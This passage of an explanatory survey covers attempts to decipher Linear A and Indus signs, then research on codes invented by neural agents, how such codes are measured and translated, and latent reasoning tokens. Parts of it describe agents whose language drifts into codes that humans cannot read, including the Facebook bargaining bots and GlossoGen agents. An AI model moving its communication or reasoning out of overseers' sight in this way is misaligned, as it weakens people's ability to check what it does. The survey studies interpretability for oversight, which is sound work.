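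Specialists have not accepted the claim. AI Clambake reported that linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing it, and Adkins still described it as under review in August. The reviewers may not be able to reach a firm conclusion, because Barber estimated in Language Log that there may be too little Linear A to prove a Semitic reading even if it is correct.

More text would help with only part of the problem. Adkins points out that with enough Linear A, a model might learn to continue a text fluently without anyone knowing what the text meant. The model would have learned which signs follow which, but translation also requires some link between the signs and the world.

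A similar claim about the Indus signs appeared on 24 November 2026, this time with a control experiment. Siva Raj, a data scientist, told National Geographic (*Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?*, 2026) that when he asked Claude to decipher the signs, it first answered that this was impossible without a Rosetta Stone, so he asked how Linear B had been deciphered. The resulting method assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. Claude guessed what each sign depicted, translated the guesses into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and checked which language's names best fitted the seals. Tamil fitted best. Raj says that he and his collaborator have deciphered 150 signs and can read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions.

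For the control, they scrambled the signs on the seals and repeated the test. If the scrambled seals had been just as easy to read, the method would have been finding patterns that weren't there. Passing this test shows that the order of the signs matters, which researchers already knew, but it doesn't show that the language is Tamil.

Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, tried a better control by putting Japanese through the same code, which produced a "reading" of the same seal. Nobody thinks the Indus people spoke Japanese, so the method can evidently produce readings in a language unrelated to the seals. Raj's comparison of three languages could still favour Tamil for a real reason, but it could also favour whichever language has the most names that are easy to draw.

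A Sanskrit specialist had suggested another kind of check in March 2025, in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, a message to INDOLOGY, a mailing list for scholars of South Asia. Earlier decipherers had read the Indus signs as real Sanskrit words in very strange combinations. He reasoned that if the readings were Sanskrit, a program that analyses Sanskrit grammar should be able to parse them. He ran the program on the readings, and also on genuine Sanskrit and texts in unrelated languages to see what success and failure looked like.

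## What kinds of code do neural agents invent?

Neural agents that are rewarded for cooperating usually invent codes that work well but look nothing like human language. Unlike decipherers, researchers can rerun an experiment with one condition changed to find out what makes a code more like human language.

### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis described the signalling game in his 1969 book *Convention*. A speaker who knows the state of the world sends a signal to a listener, who sees only the signal and has to choose an action. Both players do well if the action suits the state. According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Lewis began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code in the American Revolution, in which one lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by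 sea. One lantern doesn't resemble the land, so the opposite code would have worked just as well if both players had used it.

The players can also get stuck. If the speaker always sends the same signal, the listener has no reason to pay attention to it, and then the speaker has no reason to vary it.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had two neural networks play a referential game with pictures. Both networks receive the same two pictures, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and the listener uses it to pick a picture. In a related design, the reconstruction game, the listener has no candidates and must produce a full description of the object. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) treats the two games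 as ends of a spectrum, since a listener choosing among all possible objects is in effect reconstructing the right one.

The symbols have no meaning at first. The speaker's network gives each symbol a probability and draws one at random, and the listener picks a picture in the same way. Both networks earn a reward if the pick is right. In the most common training method, the speaker's parameters then change in proportion to

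reward × ∇ log p(m),

where p(m) is the probability it gave to the message it sent, and ∇ log p(m) is the direction of change that would make this message more likely next time. If symbol 17 happens to precede a few correct guesses about dogs, the speaker becomes more likely to send it for dogs and the listener more likely to respond to it by picking one. After many thousands of games, accidents like this have grown into a code.

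### Why the reward doesn't favour a human-like code

Human languages are largely compositional, meaning they build messages from parts with stable meanings. "Red", for example, means the same thing in "red square" and "red circle". Agents earn no extra reward for building messages this way, because the reward depends on whether the listener was right, not on the form of the message.

A very large number of different codes can earn a perfect score. Suppose there are 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, and that each message has three symbols with four choices for each. There are then 64 possible messages, and 64 × 63 × 62 × … × 1 ways to give every object its own message, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹. Each of these codes earns a perfect score, but only 6 × 24³ = 82,944 of them use one position for colour, one for shape and one for style, with a fixed symbol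 for each value.

These numbers aren't the probability that agents will invent a compositional code, because training doesn't pick codes at random. But if agents do invent one, something other than the reward must be the cause, such as the structure of the networks, the limits on their messages or the variety of objects they talk about.

### Compositional codes under tight limits

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested the effect of such limits with 64 objects of this kind. An answerer agent saw an object, and a questioner agent that couldn't see it knew which two attributes it had to report, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The questioner then reported the two attributes. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were then tested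 on the rest.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right for new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

In all three settings, the agents made no errors on the objects they had trained on. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a catalogue number for the object. A filled red triangle could be 14 then 31, or 40 then 1. This code didn't help with new objects, because they had no catalogue number yet.

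In the second setting, the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which pair of attributes it needed, and the answerer used its two replies together to pick out one of the 16 possible combinations. The second reply had no meaning apart from the first. The agents developed this code even though they had one question for each attribute and one answer for each of the 12 values, which seems like it should produce a human-like code.

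Only the third setting produced a compositional code. Because the answerer had no memory, it could not tell the first round from the second, so each symbol had to have the same meaning in both. The questioner used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. For a red square, the answers were 2 and 4. A person could learn this code from a small table and predict the conversation about an object the agents had never discussed.

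The ranking of the three settings is informative, but the exact percentages come from only about 13 held-out objects. Later work suggests the agents may have struggled with new objects partly because the whole set of objects was so small.

### Measuring how compositional a code is

The structure of a code is rarely as easy to see as it was with Kottur's third pair of agents, so researchers usually measure it with topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among messages. The score is high when similar objects have similar messages.

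The two codes below both describe four objects.

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | *aa* | *aa* |
| Red square | *ab* | *ab* |
| Blue circle | *ba* | *bb* |
| Blue square | *bb* | *ba* |

The distance between two objects is the number of attributes in which they differ. The distance between two messages is the fewest letters one must add, delete or change to turn the first into the second. Four objects make six pairs.

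| Pair | Objects | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In code A, the message distances match the object distances exactly, so the correlation is 1. For code B, the calculation uses

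correlation = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)²),

where *x* and *y* are the two distances for a pair, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. (Researchers normally use the ranks of the distances, which makes no difference here.) Both averages are 4/3, so a distance of 1 is 1/3 below average and a distance of 2 is 2/3 above it. The two pairs whose distances agree contribute 1/9 each to the top of the fraction, and the other four contribute −2/9 each, which makes −2/3. The bottom is 4/3. The topographic similarity of code B is therefore −0.5.

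Yet code B works perfectly, because every object has its own message and a listener with a list of the four would never make a mistake. The first letter gives the colour, as in code A. The problem is the second letter, because *a* means "circle" after *a* but "square" after *b*. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, 8 score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5.

Topographic similarity can also underrate a regular code. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) built a small code in which every position gives information about only one attribute. It scored only 0.82 because it used two symbols for one attribute and one for the other. They therefore added a measure called positional disentanglement. For each position, it calculates how much more information the symbol gives about the attribute it reveals most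 about than about the next best, then divides that difference by the total information in the position. The score is the average over all positions. Code A scores 1. Code B scores 0.5 because its first letter is entirely about colour, while its second letter by itself reveals nothing about either attribute.

### Codes that handle new objects without being compositional

Chaabouni and colleagues used a reconstruction game to test whether agents need a compositional code to describe new combinations of attribute values, as many researchers had assumed. Objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and training left out 10% of the combinations.

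Their accuracy on these new combinations depended mostly on how many objects there were. With two attributes of 10 values each, the agents failed on all the new combinations. With two attributes of 100 values each, their accuracy averaged over 90%. The agents needed to see each value in combination with many others, not simply to have more examples. When the researchers kept the number of examples at 10,000 but drew them from increasingly large sets of possible objects, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8%. Kottur's 64 objects may therefore have been too few, and agents with more objects to describe might not need such tight limits to cope with new ones.

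Their codes still weren't compositional. The researchers compared accuracy on new combinations with three measures of compositionality, including the two above, in 141 versions of the game. They found a statistically significant correlation in only four, about what chance could produce. But most versions had at most ten runs, too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. A version with many successful runs provides stronger evidence. Among its codes that got more than 98% of new combinations right, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

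They examined two of these codes, both more than 99% accurate, by shuffling parts of the messages. One had a positional disentanglement of 0.70. When they kept its third symbol and shuffled the other two, the listener still got one attribute right 89% of the time. In the other code, which scored 0.05, the symbols had meaning only in combination. Whichever symbol they kept, the listener got neither attribute right more than 8% of the time.

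Kober's method would have failed on a code like the second. She could infer that two signs shared a consonant because signs in Linear B keep roughly the same value from word to word. Signs in the second code have no stable value, although the code is perfectly systematic from the listener's point of view.

New listeners did generally learn a trained speaker's code faster if it was more compositional. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was 0.87 for listeners of the original design, but only 0.35 for a different type of network. Kharitonov (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, found that for some tasks agents learn a non-compositional code just as fast or faster. A person trying to read a code is also a new listener, though, and Chaabouni and colleagues mention that they had difficulty analysing the more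 tangled codes.

### Agents that could talk about noise

A researcher who knows what each message was about can still misread it. In the original picture game, Lazaridou and her colleagues could not tell whether the symbols stood for kinds of object, such as beavers. They tried another version in which the speaker and listener saw different pictures of the same two kinds of object, so the agents could no longer rely on details of a particular photograph. There were early signs that the symbols now stood for concepts.

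Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both versions with pictures of 463 kinds of object. A network already trained to recognise objects turned each picture into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the agents received instead of the picture. The researchers then replaced these vectors with random numbers, which depicted nothing.

| Training | Same pictures | Different pictures | Random noise |
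|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Both pairs of agents did very well on noise, where guessing would give 50%. Agents that had learned to name objects such as beavers would have had no way to describe noise, so these agents were evidently comparing the two vectors on some numerical property and signalling which one had more of it. This explanation is supported by a further test. When the researchers kept the same two noise vectors but made the other one the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time.

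*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes this result as unsurprising, because the easiest way to tell two pictures apart is to compute a sort of fingerprint from low-level details. Its own experiments use a harder game in which the listener must pick the target from 128 pictures.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also compared how the agents represented the pictures internally. They calculated how similar each agent's vectors were for every pair of pictures, and correlated these similarities between agents. In the first version, the correlation between speaker and listener was 0.98, but the correlation between either of them and the original picture vectors was only 0.33. The speaker's vectors for two avocados were very different, while its vectors for a cabin in a field and a telephone were nearly identical.

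So two networks can agree almost perfectly on a representation that doesn't match human concepts. This limits attempts to read one model's vectors by translating them into another's, as vec2vec does. A good match shows that the two models are organised alike, but not what the vectors mean.

### Long messages for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents would also use short messages for common items. The speaker had to identify one of 1,000 items, the most common of which came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. Each message could be up to 30 symbols long, including the symbol that marked its end.

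The agents instead gave the most common items the longest messages, and nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length. The table gives the average message length with an alphabet of 40 symbols, with common items weighted more heavily than rare ones.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
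| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents without a penalty | 29.40 |

To find the cause, the researchers looked at networks before any training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages and behaved like random typists. But long messages of the kind trained speakers produced left untrained listeners in more distinct internal states, which made the messages easier to tell apart. Speakers learned to use long messages for this reason, since nothing penalized extra symbols. When the researchers added a small penalty for each symbol, common items got shorter messages, as in human languages. If the penalty was too large, the agents never learned to communicate.

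A decipherer would be wrong to assume that the short messages were common words. The messages also repeat the same symbol many times in a row. Sproat used frequent immediate repetition as one of the signs that distinguish non-linguistic symbols from writing, so his test would probably classify this code as non-linguistic, even though the agents use it to identify 1,000 items with over 99% accuracy. Tests based on human writing are a poor guide to codes that arose under different pressures.

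### Does anyone use the message?

A message may vary with what the speaker sees and still have no effect on the listener. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message is related to what the speaker observes or does, from positive listening, in which the message changes what the listener does. The paper reports a case where speakers signalled even though their messages didn't change what the listeners did.

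They trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chooses an action and its reward depends on both choices. The possible rewards changed every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, each agent could send the other a symbol. The researchers measured positive signalling by how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action:

Σ p(a,m) log [p(a,m) ÷ (p(a) p(m))],

where p(a,m) is how often action *a* and message *m* occur together, and the sum covers all pairs. If the two are unrelated, the result is 0. If there are two equally common actions and the message always reveals which is coming, it is 0.69.

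In games with two actions, the agents scored 0.20, and a chart of messages against actions suggested that one of them was announcing its plans. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. These agents could not communicate, yet the messages they sent still scored 0.20.

The speaker's action and message came from the same internal layers, which had learned to separate situations by the action they called for, so the message reflected the action as a side effect. When the researchers gave each agent separate networks for acting and for sending messages, the score fell to 0.03.

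To detect positive listening, Lowe and colleagues propose holding the situation fixed, substituting each possible message in turn, and measuring how much the listener's choice of action changes. In this experiment, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The listener could already infer from the rewards what the speaker would probably do, so it learned little from the message.

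This failure is unlikely in a simple referential game, where the listener can identify the target only from the message, so success is good evidence that it uses the message. The failure is much more likely when the listener has other information. Kottur's first answerer, for example, could do its job while mostly ignoring the questions.

Tests for listening can also mislead. Averaging over many games can hide real communication, because a listener that uses a message well may respond to it differently in different situations. Removing the messages can suggest communication where there is none, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, even if the missing part contained nothing useful. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines listening more loosely, so that a listener that processes a message and then disregards it still counts. The stricter test is more useful for finding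 out what made a model act as it did.

The same distinction applies to reasoning. A latent vector that varies with the problem might contain a step of the solution, or it might be a by-product that the rest of the model never uses, and researchers can determine which only by intervening on the vector.

### What happened to Facebook's negotiation bots

Many news reports misdescribed the best-known case of agents inventing a language. In the summer of 2017, stories spread that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm after the bots began talking in a secret language. Netimperative and The Independent corrected these reports at the time.

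For *Deal or No Deal?*, a study of bargaining, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. Each person valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's values. The researchers first trained a model to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for getting a better deal.

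When both copies learned from this practice, their English became garbled. In one exchange from lead researcher Mike Lewis's slides (*Deal or No Deal?*), a bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating the last two words. The reward depended only on the deal, so nothing kept the bots' language close to English.

The researchers fixed the problem by letting only one copy learn while the other kept imitating people, and by training the learner for one round on human conversations after every four rounds of practice. Facebook's *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate* described this at the time of publication, before the alarming stories, and added that most people who bargained with the finished bots didn't realise they were talking to a machine. In eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, a spokesperson said the researchers had stopped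 the bots from creating their own language because it wasn't what they had set out to study. Mike Lewis similarly explained that they wanted "bots who could talk to people".

Some reports also described the garbled English as a shorthand that both bots understood. It may have been, but the strange text alone doesn't show this. The repeated words could have stood for quantities or been a harmless habit that the reward never corrected. Finding out would require changing the number of repetitions to see whether the other bot made a different deal, the test Lowe and colleagues later proposed.

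The true story is more relevant to latent reasoning than the popular one because the bots started with human language and lost it under a reward that ignored language. Preventing this took continued training on human text. Even then, the bot that practised bargaining predicted human messages slightly less well than the one that only imitated people, although this may partly reflect its different strategy.

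### Agents built from language models

Most of the findings above come from small networks that started with random parameters and had never seen a human language. The picture games and the games of Lowe and colleagues used very simple networks. The others used recurrent networks, a somewhat more complex but older design that reads a message one symbol at a time. In their 2020 study, Chaabouni and colleagues could not get transformers, the design behind today's language models, to learn the game at all. The specific scores and message lengths may therefore not apply to language models, but the argument about the reward does, because it doesn't depend on the type of network.

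Researchers have since begun to use language models as the players. According to *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, the earliest such work had one model, Llama-3-70B, play both speaker and listener without changing its parameters. Agents like these can adapt only through the text they receive, such as instructions and a record of earlier rounds. The same paper reports that changing how such agents store their memories changes the codes they develop. This result, from agents that already know English, supports Kottur's finding that memory helps determine the form of a code.

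Experiments with the older agents tested whether a human-like code would appear. Because language models already know English, researchers can use them to study how far an existing human language changes under the demands of a task, as Facebook's researchers did by accident. *GlossoGen* (2026) documents such change among language-model agents that are purely cooperative. The bargaining bots had partly conflicting goals, so this result suggests that a language can drift even when agents have nothing to gain by outwitting each other.

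Drift may also occur without training. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts models that handle both text and pictures to develop a language variety suited to a referential game. It measures how efficient the variety is and how hard it is for outsiders to interpret. The second measurement fills a gap in older research, which mostly scored codes by their structure. Topographic similarity can show that a code is irregular, but a regular code may still be unreadable to someone who doesn't know what its parts stand for.

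## Can an invented code be translated into human language?

Researchers have translated agents' messages into rough English. The translations are most reliable when the researchers know what situation each message was about. Without that knowledge, they can still compare a large collection of messages with a large collection of English sentences. The resulting translations are fluent, but much of their detail comes from the program that writes the English.

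### Messages between cars that can't see each other

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied agents that send each other vectors of 64 numbers. They called this code neuralese, a name people now also use for latent reasoning. In their hardest task, two cars had to reach their destinations without colliding, though neither could see the other. At each step, an agent's network used its own position, its memory and the other car's latest message to choose a move, update its memory and send a new message. The other two tasks were referential games with a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs.

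The researchers took their English data from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. They also paid people online to play nearly 400 rounds of the driving game, using messages of one to three words.

There was no parallel text, because nobody speaks both English and neuralese. Putting a person and an agent in the same position wouldn't produce any, because they might choose to communicate different things. For example, an agent might send its exact coordinates where a person would say "in the intersection".

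One simple method is to translate a vector as the phrase people use most often in the situations where agents send that vector. The slides for *Translating Neuralese* show why this fails. People say "not sure" in many situations, so it is often the most likely translation even though the listener learns nothing from it.

### Matching beliefs

Andreas and his colleagues instead defined a message's meaning by what a listener could conclude from it. If the listener knows how often speakers send message *m* in each situation *s*, its belief after receiving the message is

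β(s) = p(m|s) p(s) ÷ Σ p(m|s′) p(s′),

where p(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, p(m|s) is how often a speaker in that situation sends the message, and the sum covers all the possible situations. A phrase is a good translation of a vector if it leads to nearly the same belief. The difference between the two beliefs is

D = Σ β(s) log [β(s) ÷ β′(s)],

where β is the belief after the vector and β′ the belief after the phrase. If the beliefs are identical, D is zero. A listener's own view of the road also affects its beliefs, so the full method averages D over the circumstances in which speakers are likely to use the messages. The program then picks the phrase with the lowest average.

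Suppose a car is equally likely to be crossing an intersection or waiting. The agent sends a certain vector 80% of the time when the car is crossing and 20% of the time when the car is waiting, so a listener who receives the vector should be 80% confident that the car is crossing. People in the same two situations use three phrases.

| Phrase | Used when crossing | Used when waiting | Belief that the car is crossing | How often it accompanies the vector | D |
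|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Crossing" | 30% | 10% | 75% | 26% | 0.007 |
| "Not sure" | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0.193 |
| "Waiting" | 10% | 30% | 25% | 14% | 0.666 |

For "crossing", D is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.25) = 0.007. Matching beliefs therefore selects "crossing", while matching by co-occurrence selects "not sure".

The program can only choose from a fixed list of phrases that people have used, such as the 50 most common two-word phrases about birds. It can't compose a sentence, and it returns the closest phrase even when none fits well. A high D for that phrase would at least indicate a poor fit.

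### True translations and useful ones

A translation can lead to the right action by giving the listener a false belief. Andreas and colleagues imagine one language with a name for every shape, and another with only two words, "few" for shapes with few sides and "many" for shapes with many. The listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The most accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but in their example only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever, so a translator designed only to maximize the score would choose "few". Andreas and colleagues instead matched messages by the beliefs they produce in a listener, because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. Someone overseeing a model's reasoning has even more reason to want the accurate translation.

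They also proved that a listener who relies on accurate translations can't do much worse at the task. The proof covers a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1. It assumes the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs. If the difference in beliefs is at most D, translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D).

This follows from a standard inequality, which implies that moving from one belief to the other changes the expected reward of any action by at most √(D/2). A listener who heard the translation may therefore undervalue the best action under the original belief by up to √(D/2), and overvalue another action by up to the same amount. If the listener chooses that other action, the expected reward falls by at most the sum of the two errors, √(2D). In the driving example, the limit is 0.12 for "crossing"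 and 0.62 for "not sure". The limit for "waiting" is 1.15, which is uninformative because the reward can't fall by more than 1.

A second result applies when people play in different ways, such as when some drivers report absolute positions and others relative ones. If each group has its own phrases and one group's phrases match the agent's messages exactly, the method will always choose from that group, however small it is. But if agents communicate something that no person in the data mentioned, the right translation won't be among the candidates.

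Andreas and colleagues tested the translations on a simple program that imitated a human listener. They gave the program a translated phrase and two possible situations, and asked which one the agent had been in. The program agreed with real people's choices 77% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Task | Translation by co-occurrence | Translation by matching beliefs | People's own phrases | Agents using vectors |
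|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 72% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
| Birds | 57% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Driving | 45% | 57% | 77% | 85% |

The translated colour messages did slightly better than people's own descriptions, apparently because the agents had a better strategy for telling two colours apart and the translation preserved it. For birds, the phrases suggest that the agents relied on size and colour.

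The driving translations were only a little better than guessing. When an agent drove alongside a recording of a human player and received translations of that player's messages, the completion rate was 67%, the same as with translations based on co-occurrence and three points higher than with random phrases. The method worked well when a message only had to distinguish two visible objects, but much less well in the driving task, which took many steps.

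### Translating without shared situations

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages without any record of what people said in the same situations. They describe the earlier method as relying on parallel data, because agents and people had played the same games. That description fits the situations, but nobody had paired any vector with its translation.

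Levy and colleagues had agents play a referential game with everyday photographs. The speaker described a photo in six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the listener had to pick it out from ten. The four versions of the game differed in the other nine photos. The researchers then trained a translation program on the agents' messages and on English captions, without matching captions to messages. As with vec2vec, a text translated into the other language and back had to roughly match the original.

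| Game | The other photos, if the target is a giraffe | Listener correct | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | One from each of nine other categories | 78% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Category | Other giraffes | 71% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Random | Any photos | 80% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Supercategory | Animals of any kind | 77% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Untrained agents | | 14% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The references were five captions people wrote for the photo, and each translation received its best score against any of them. The CLIP score measures how well the translation fits the photo itself, and real captions scored 0.29 on this measure.

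Levy and colleagues conclude that a code is easier to translate when it develops around a variety of subjects, which they call semantic diversity. When the other photos come from different categories, the speaker has a reason to convey the target's category, which captions usually mention too. Agents that had to distinguish one kind of animal from another used more of their symbols, and their messages were less predictable and the hardest to translate.

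Diversity can't be the whole explanation, because the random game also had varied photos and scored below the game with only giraffes. That gap may be partly due to chance, since the BLEU scores come from only three codes per game. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents shown ten photos of giraffes signalled simple features such as the camera angle, the background or the size of the object. This took fewer symbols, and the more repetitive messages were easier to translate.

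If they are right, the score for that game is misleading. A message about the camera angle doesn't mean "a giraffe standing in a field", even if the photo shows one. BLEU and CLIP measure how well a translation fits the photo, so they can give a high score to a translation that misses what the agents were communicating. This could also happen with the agents that turned out to be able to communicate about noise.

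### How much of the translation was in the message?

The translations often get the main subject right but are unreliable on other details. A woman on a tennis court became "A man on a court with a tennis racket". A table with a laptop and a second monitor became "A table with a laptop and a mouse", though the photo shows no mouse. Levy and colleagues chose these examples from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so typical translations are worse.

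They also checked directly what the messages were about, using single-subject photos from the inter-category game. For 67% of the messages, more than half of the photos that prompted the message belonged to one broad category, such as animals. That share exceeded 90% for only 23% of the messages.

The messages were too predictable to contain much more. Their average entropy was between 6.8 and 9.3 bits, depending on the game, which limits how much information they could carry about a photo. Picking one photo out of ten takes only 3.3 bits. A typical caption has 10 or 11 words, or about 50 letters, and contains about 75 bits at 1.5 bits per letter. Even if captions are twice as predictable as ordinary English, most of the information in each translated sentence must have come from patterns the program had learned from captions.

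Levy and colleagues also tried the program on Chinese captions. The program translated one about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field". This is a confabulation, a fluent and plausible statement that the source does not support. A reader who knew no Chinese and couldn't see the photo would have no reason to doubt it.

The near-zero score for untrained agents doesn't rule out that the program could score well just by writing plausible captions, because it wrote no plausible captions for those agents. Their messages had no useful patterns to learn from, and the program's output contained none of the word sequences in its training captions. A harder control would score each translation against the captions of a different photo, to measure how well a generic caption does. The CLIP scores are less encouraging, because the translations closed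 only 18% to 29% of the gap between untrained agents and real captions.

Levy and colleagues leave a better test for future work. A researcher could translate a message into English and back into the code, then check whether the listener still picks the right photo. This would test the translation against how the agents themselves use the code.

### Which kind of evidence is an anchor?

A decipherer would call the shared situations in *Translating Neuralese* an anchor, like the pictures beside the words on the Linear B tablets. Patterns within a set of messages, like those in Kober's grid, only relate signs to one another.

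Levy and colleagues had a weak anchor too, because the captions described the same collection of photographs the agents saw, so the messages and captions covered the same subjects in much the same proportions. The agents also processed the photographs with a network already trained to recognise human categories of object. Scholars of Linear A would be in a similar position if they had thousands of readable accounts from the same storerooms.

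In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2017) tested whether shared pictures could link human languages, for which translations can be checked. One agent described photos in English and another in Japanese, and each learned to pick out the photo the other was describing. The English and Japanese captions they learned from belonged to different photos. From English to Japanese, the best version scored 35.3 BLEU, compared with 38.6 for a program trained on captions in both languages for the same photos. On a smaller English–German collection, the scores were 6.5 and 17.2. Translation failed without a shared visual space. Even with one, the agents struggled with abstract sentences, a serious limitation for translating reasoning.

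Language models can also learn a code from shared situations. In *GlossoGen*, one agent sees the symptoms of a fictional alien and another knows the remedies, and every character they send takes time. Under this pressure, strong models replaced English with a terse code that people couldn't understand. The researchers then swapped in newcomers that had seen earlier messages and the actions that went with them, but not the discussions in which the agents had agreed on terms. The newcomers learned the code, even when they were weaker models that had failed to invent one. An overseer with access to the discussions would be better placed than the newcomers, because it could read the inventors' own explanations of their terms.

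A model may also be better than a person at reading a similar model's code. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, 15 people tried to match descriptions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to one of ten flags. They were right 85% of the time when the descriptions were in plain English, but only 43% when they were in a language invented to be efficient. A second copy of GPT-4o, which also had no glossary, scored 97% and 71%. Length probably explains part of the drop from English to the invented language, since the English descriptions had up to five words and the invented ones had only one.

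When researchers know which picture each message describes, they can also use a simpler search. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) group messages by a known property of the picture, such as an object's shape. Their program looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol, then discards those where the symbol is the same in all groups. It can find only properties the researchers thought to list, and it would miss codes like one Chaabouni and her colleagues examined, whose symbols had meaning only in combination.

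### Does the receiver use what the message contains?

Lowe and colleagues' question of whether the listener uses a message also arises for language models that communicate in vectors, and Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested it. One model works on a problem in latent steps and passes its stored attention data to another, which writes the answer. Zhang and Emu replaced this message with one about a different problem from the same test. They could then split the effect on accuracy into two parts:

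total effect = effect of a message about another problem + effect of the right content.

The table gives the results in percentage points for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Model | Total effect | Message about another problem | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 4 billion | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School mathematics | 8 billion | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
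| Competition mathematics | 4 billion | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 8 billion | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

The messages seemed to give the smaller model almost no benefit on school mathematics because a harmful effect and a helpful one nearly cancelled out. On competition mathematics, the larger model kept most of its gain even when the message was about the wrong problem. The samples were small, with only 40 problems for the competition result, and the 1.9 points gained from the right content could be due to chance. A perfect translation of the messages might therefore explain very little of why they helped.

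## Can compressed reasoning tokens be read like a script?

Abstract tokens are the form of latent reasoning that looks most like a script. They are separate signs from a fixed list, written in order, so a researcher can count them and compare where each one appears. The clearest example is Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which IBM researchers introduced in April 2026. A model trained this way writes a short string of invented tokens instead of reasoning in words, then answers in ordinary language. Researchers have no key to what the tokens mean, and the strings may not contain the reasoning at all.

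### How a model learns to use meaningless tokens

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 tokens, named A to Z, then AA, AB and so on, to the vocabularies of existing language models. The vectors for these tokens started as random numbers. Each model could write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before each answer.

In the first phase of training, the model receives a prompt, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. An attention mask, a rule about which positions can draw on which others, lets the abstract tokens draw on the written solution but stops the answer from doing so. Information from the solution can therefore reach the answer only through the positions of the abstract tokens. In the first round, the researchers choose these tokens at random. In later rounds, the model chooses them after seeing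 the solution.

In the second phase, self-distillation, the model writes a string from the prompt alone, without the written solution, and the researchers train it on that string followed by the correct answer. They run both phases three times. The final stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several strings and answers for each prompt, another language model scores the answers from 0 to 10, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring instructions concern only the quality of the answer.

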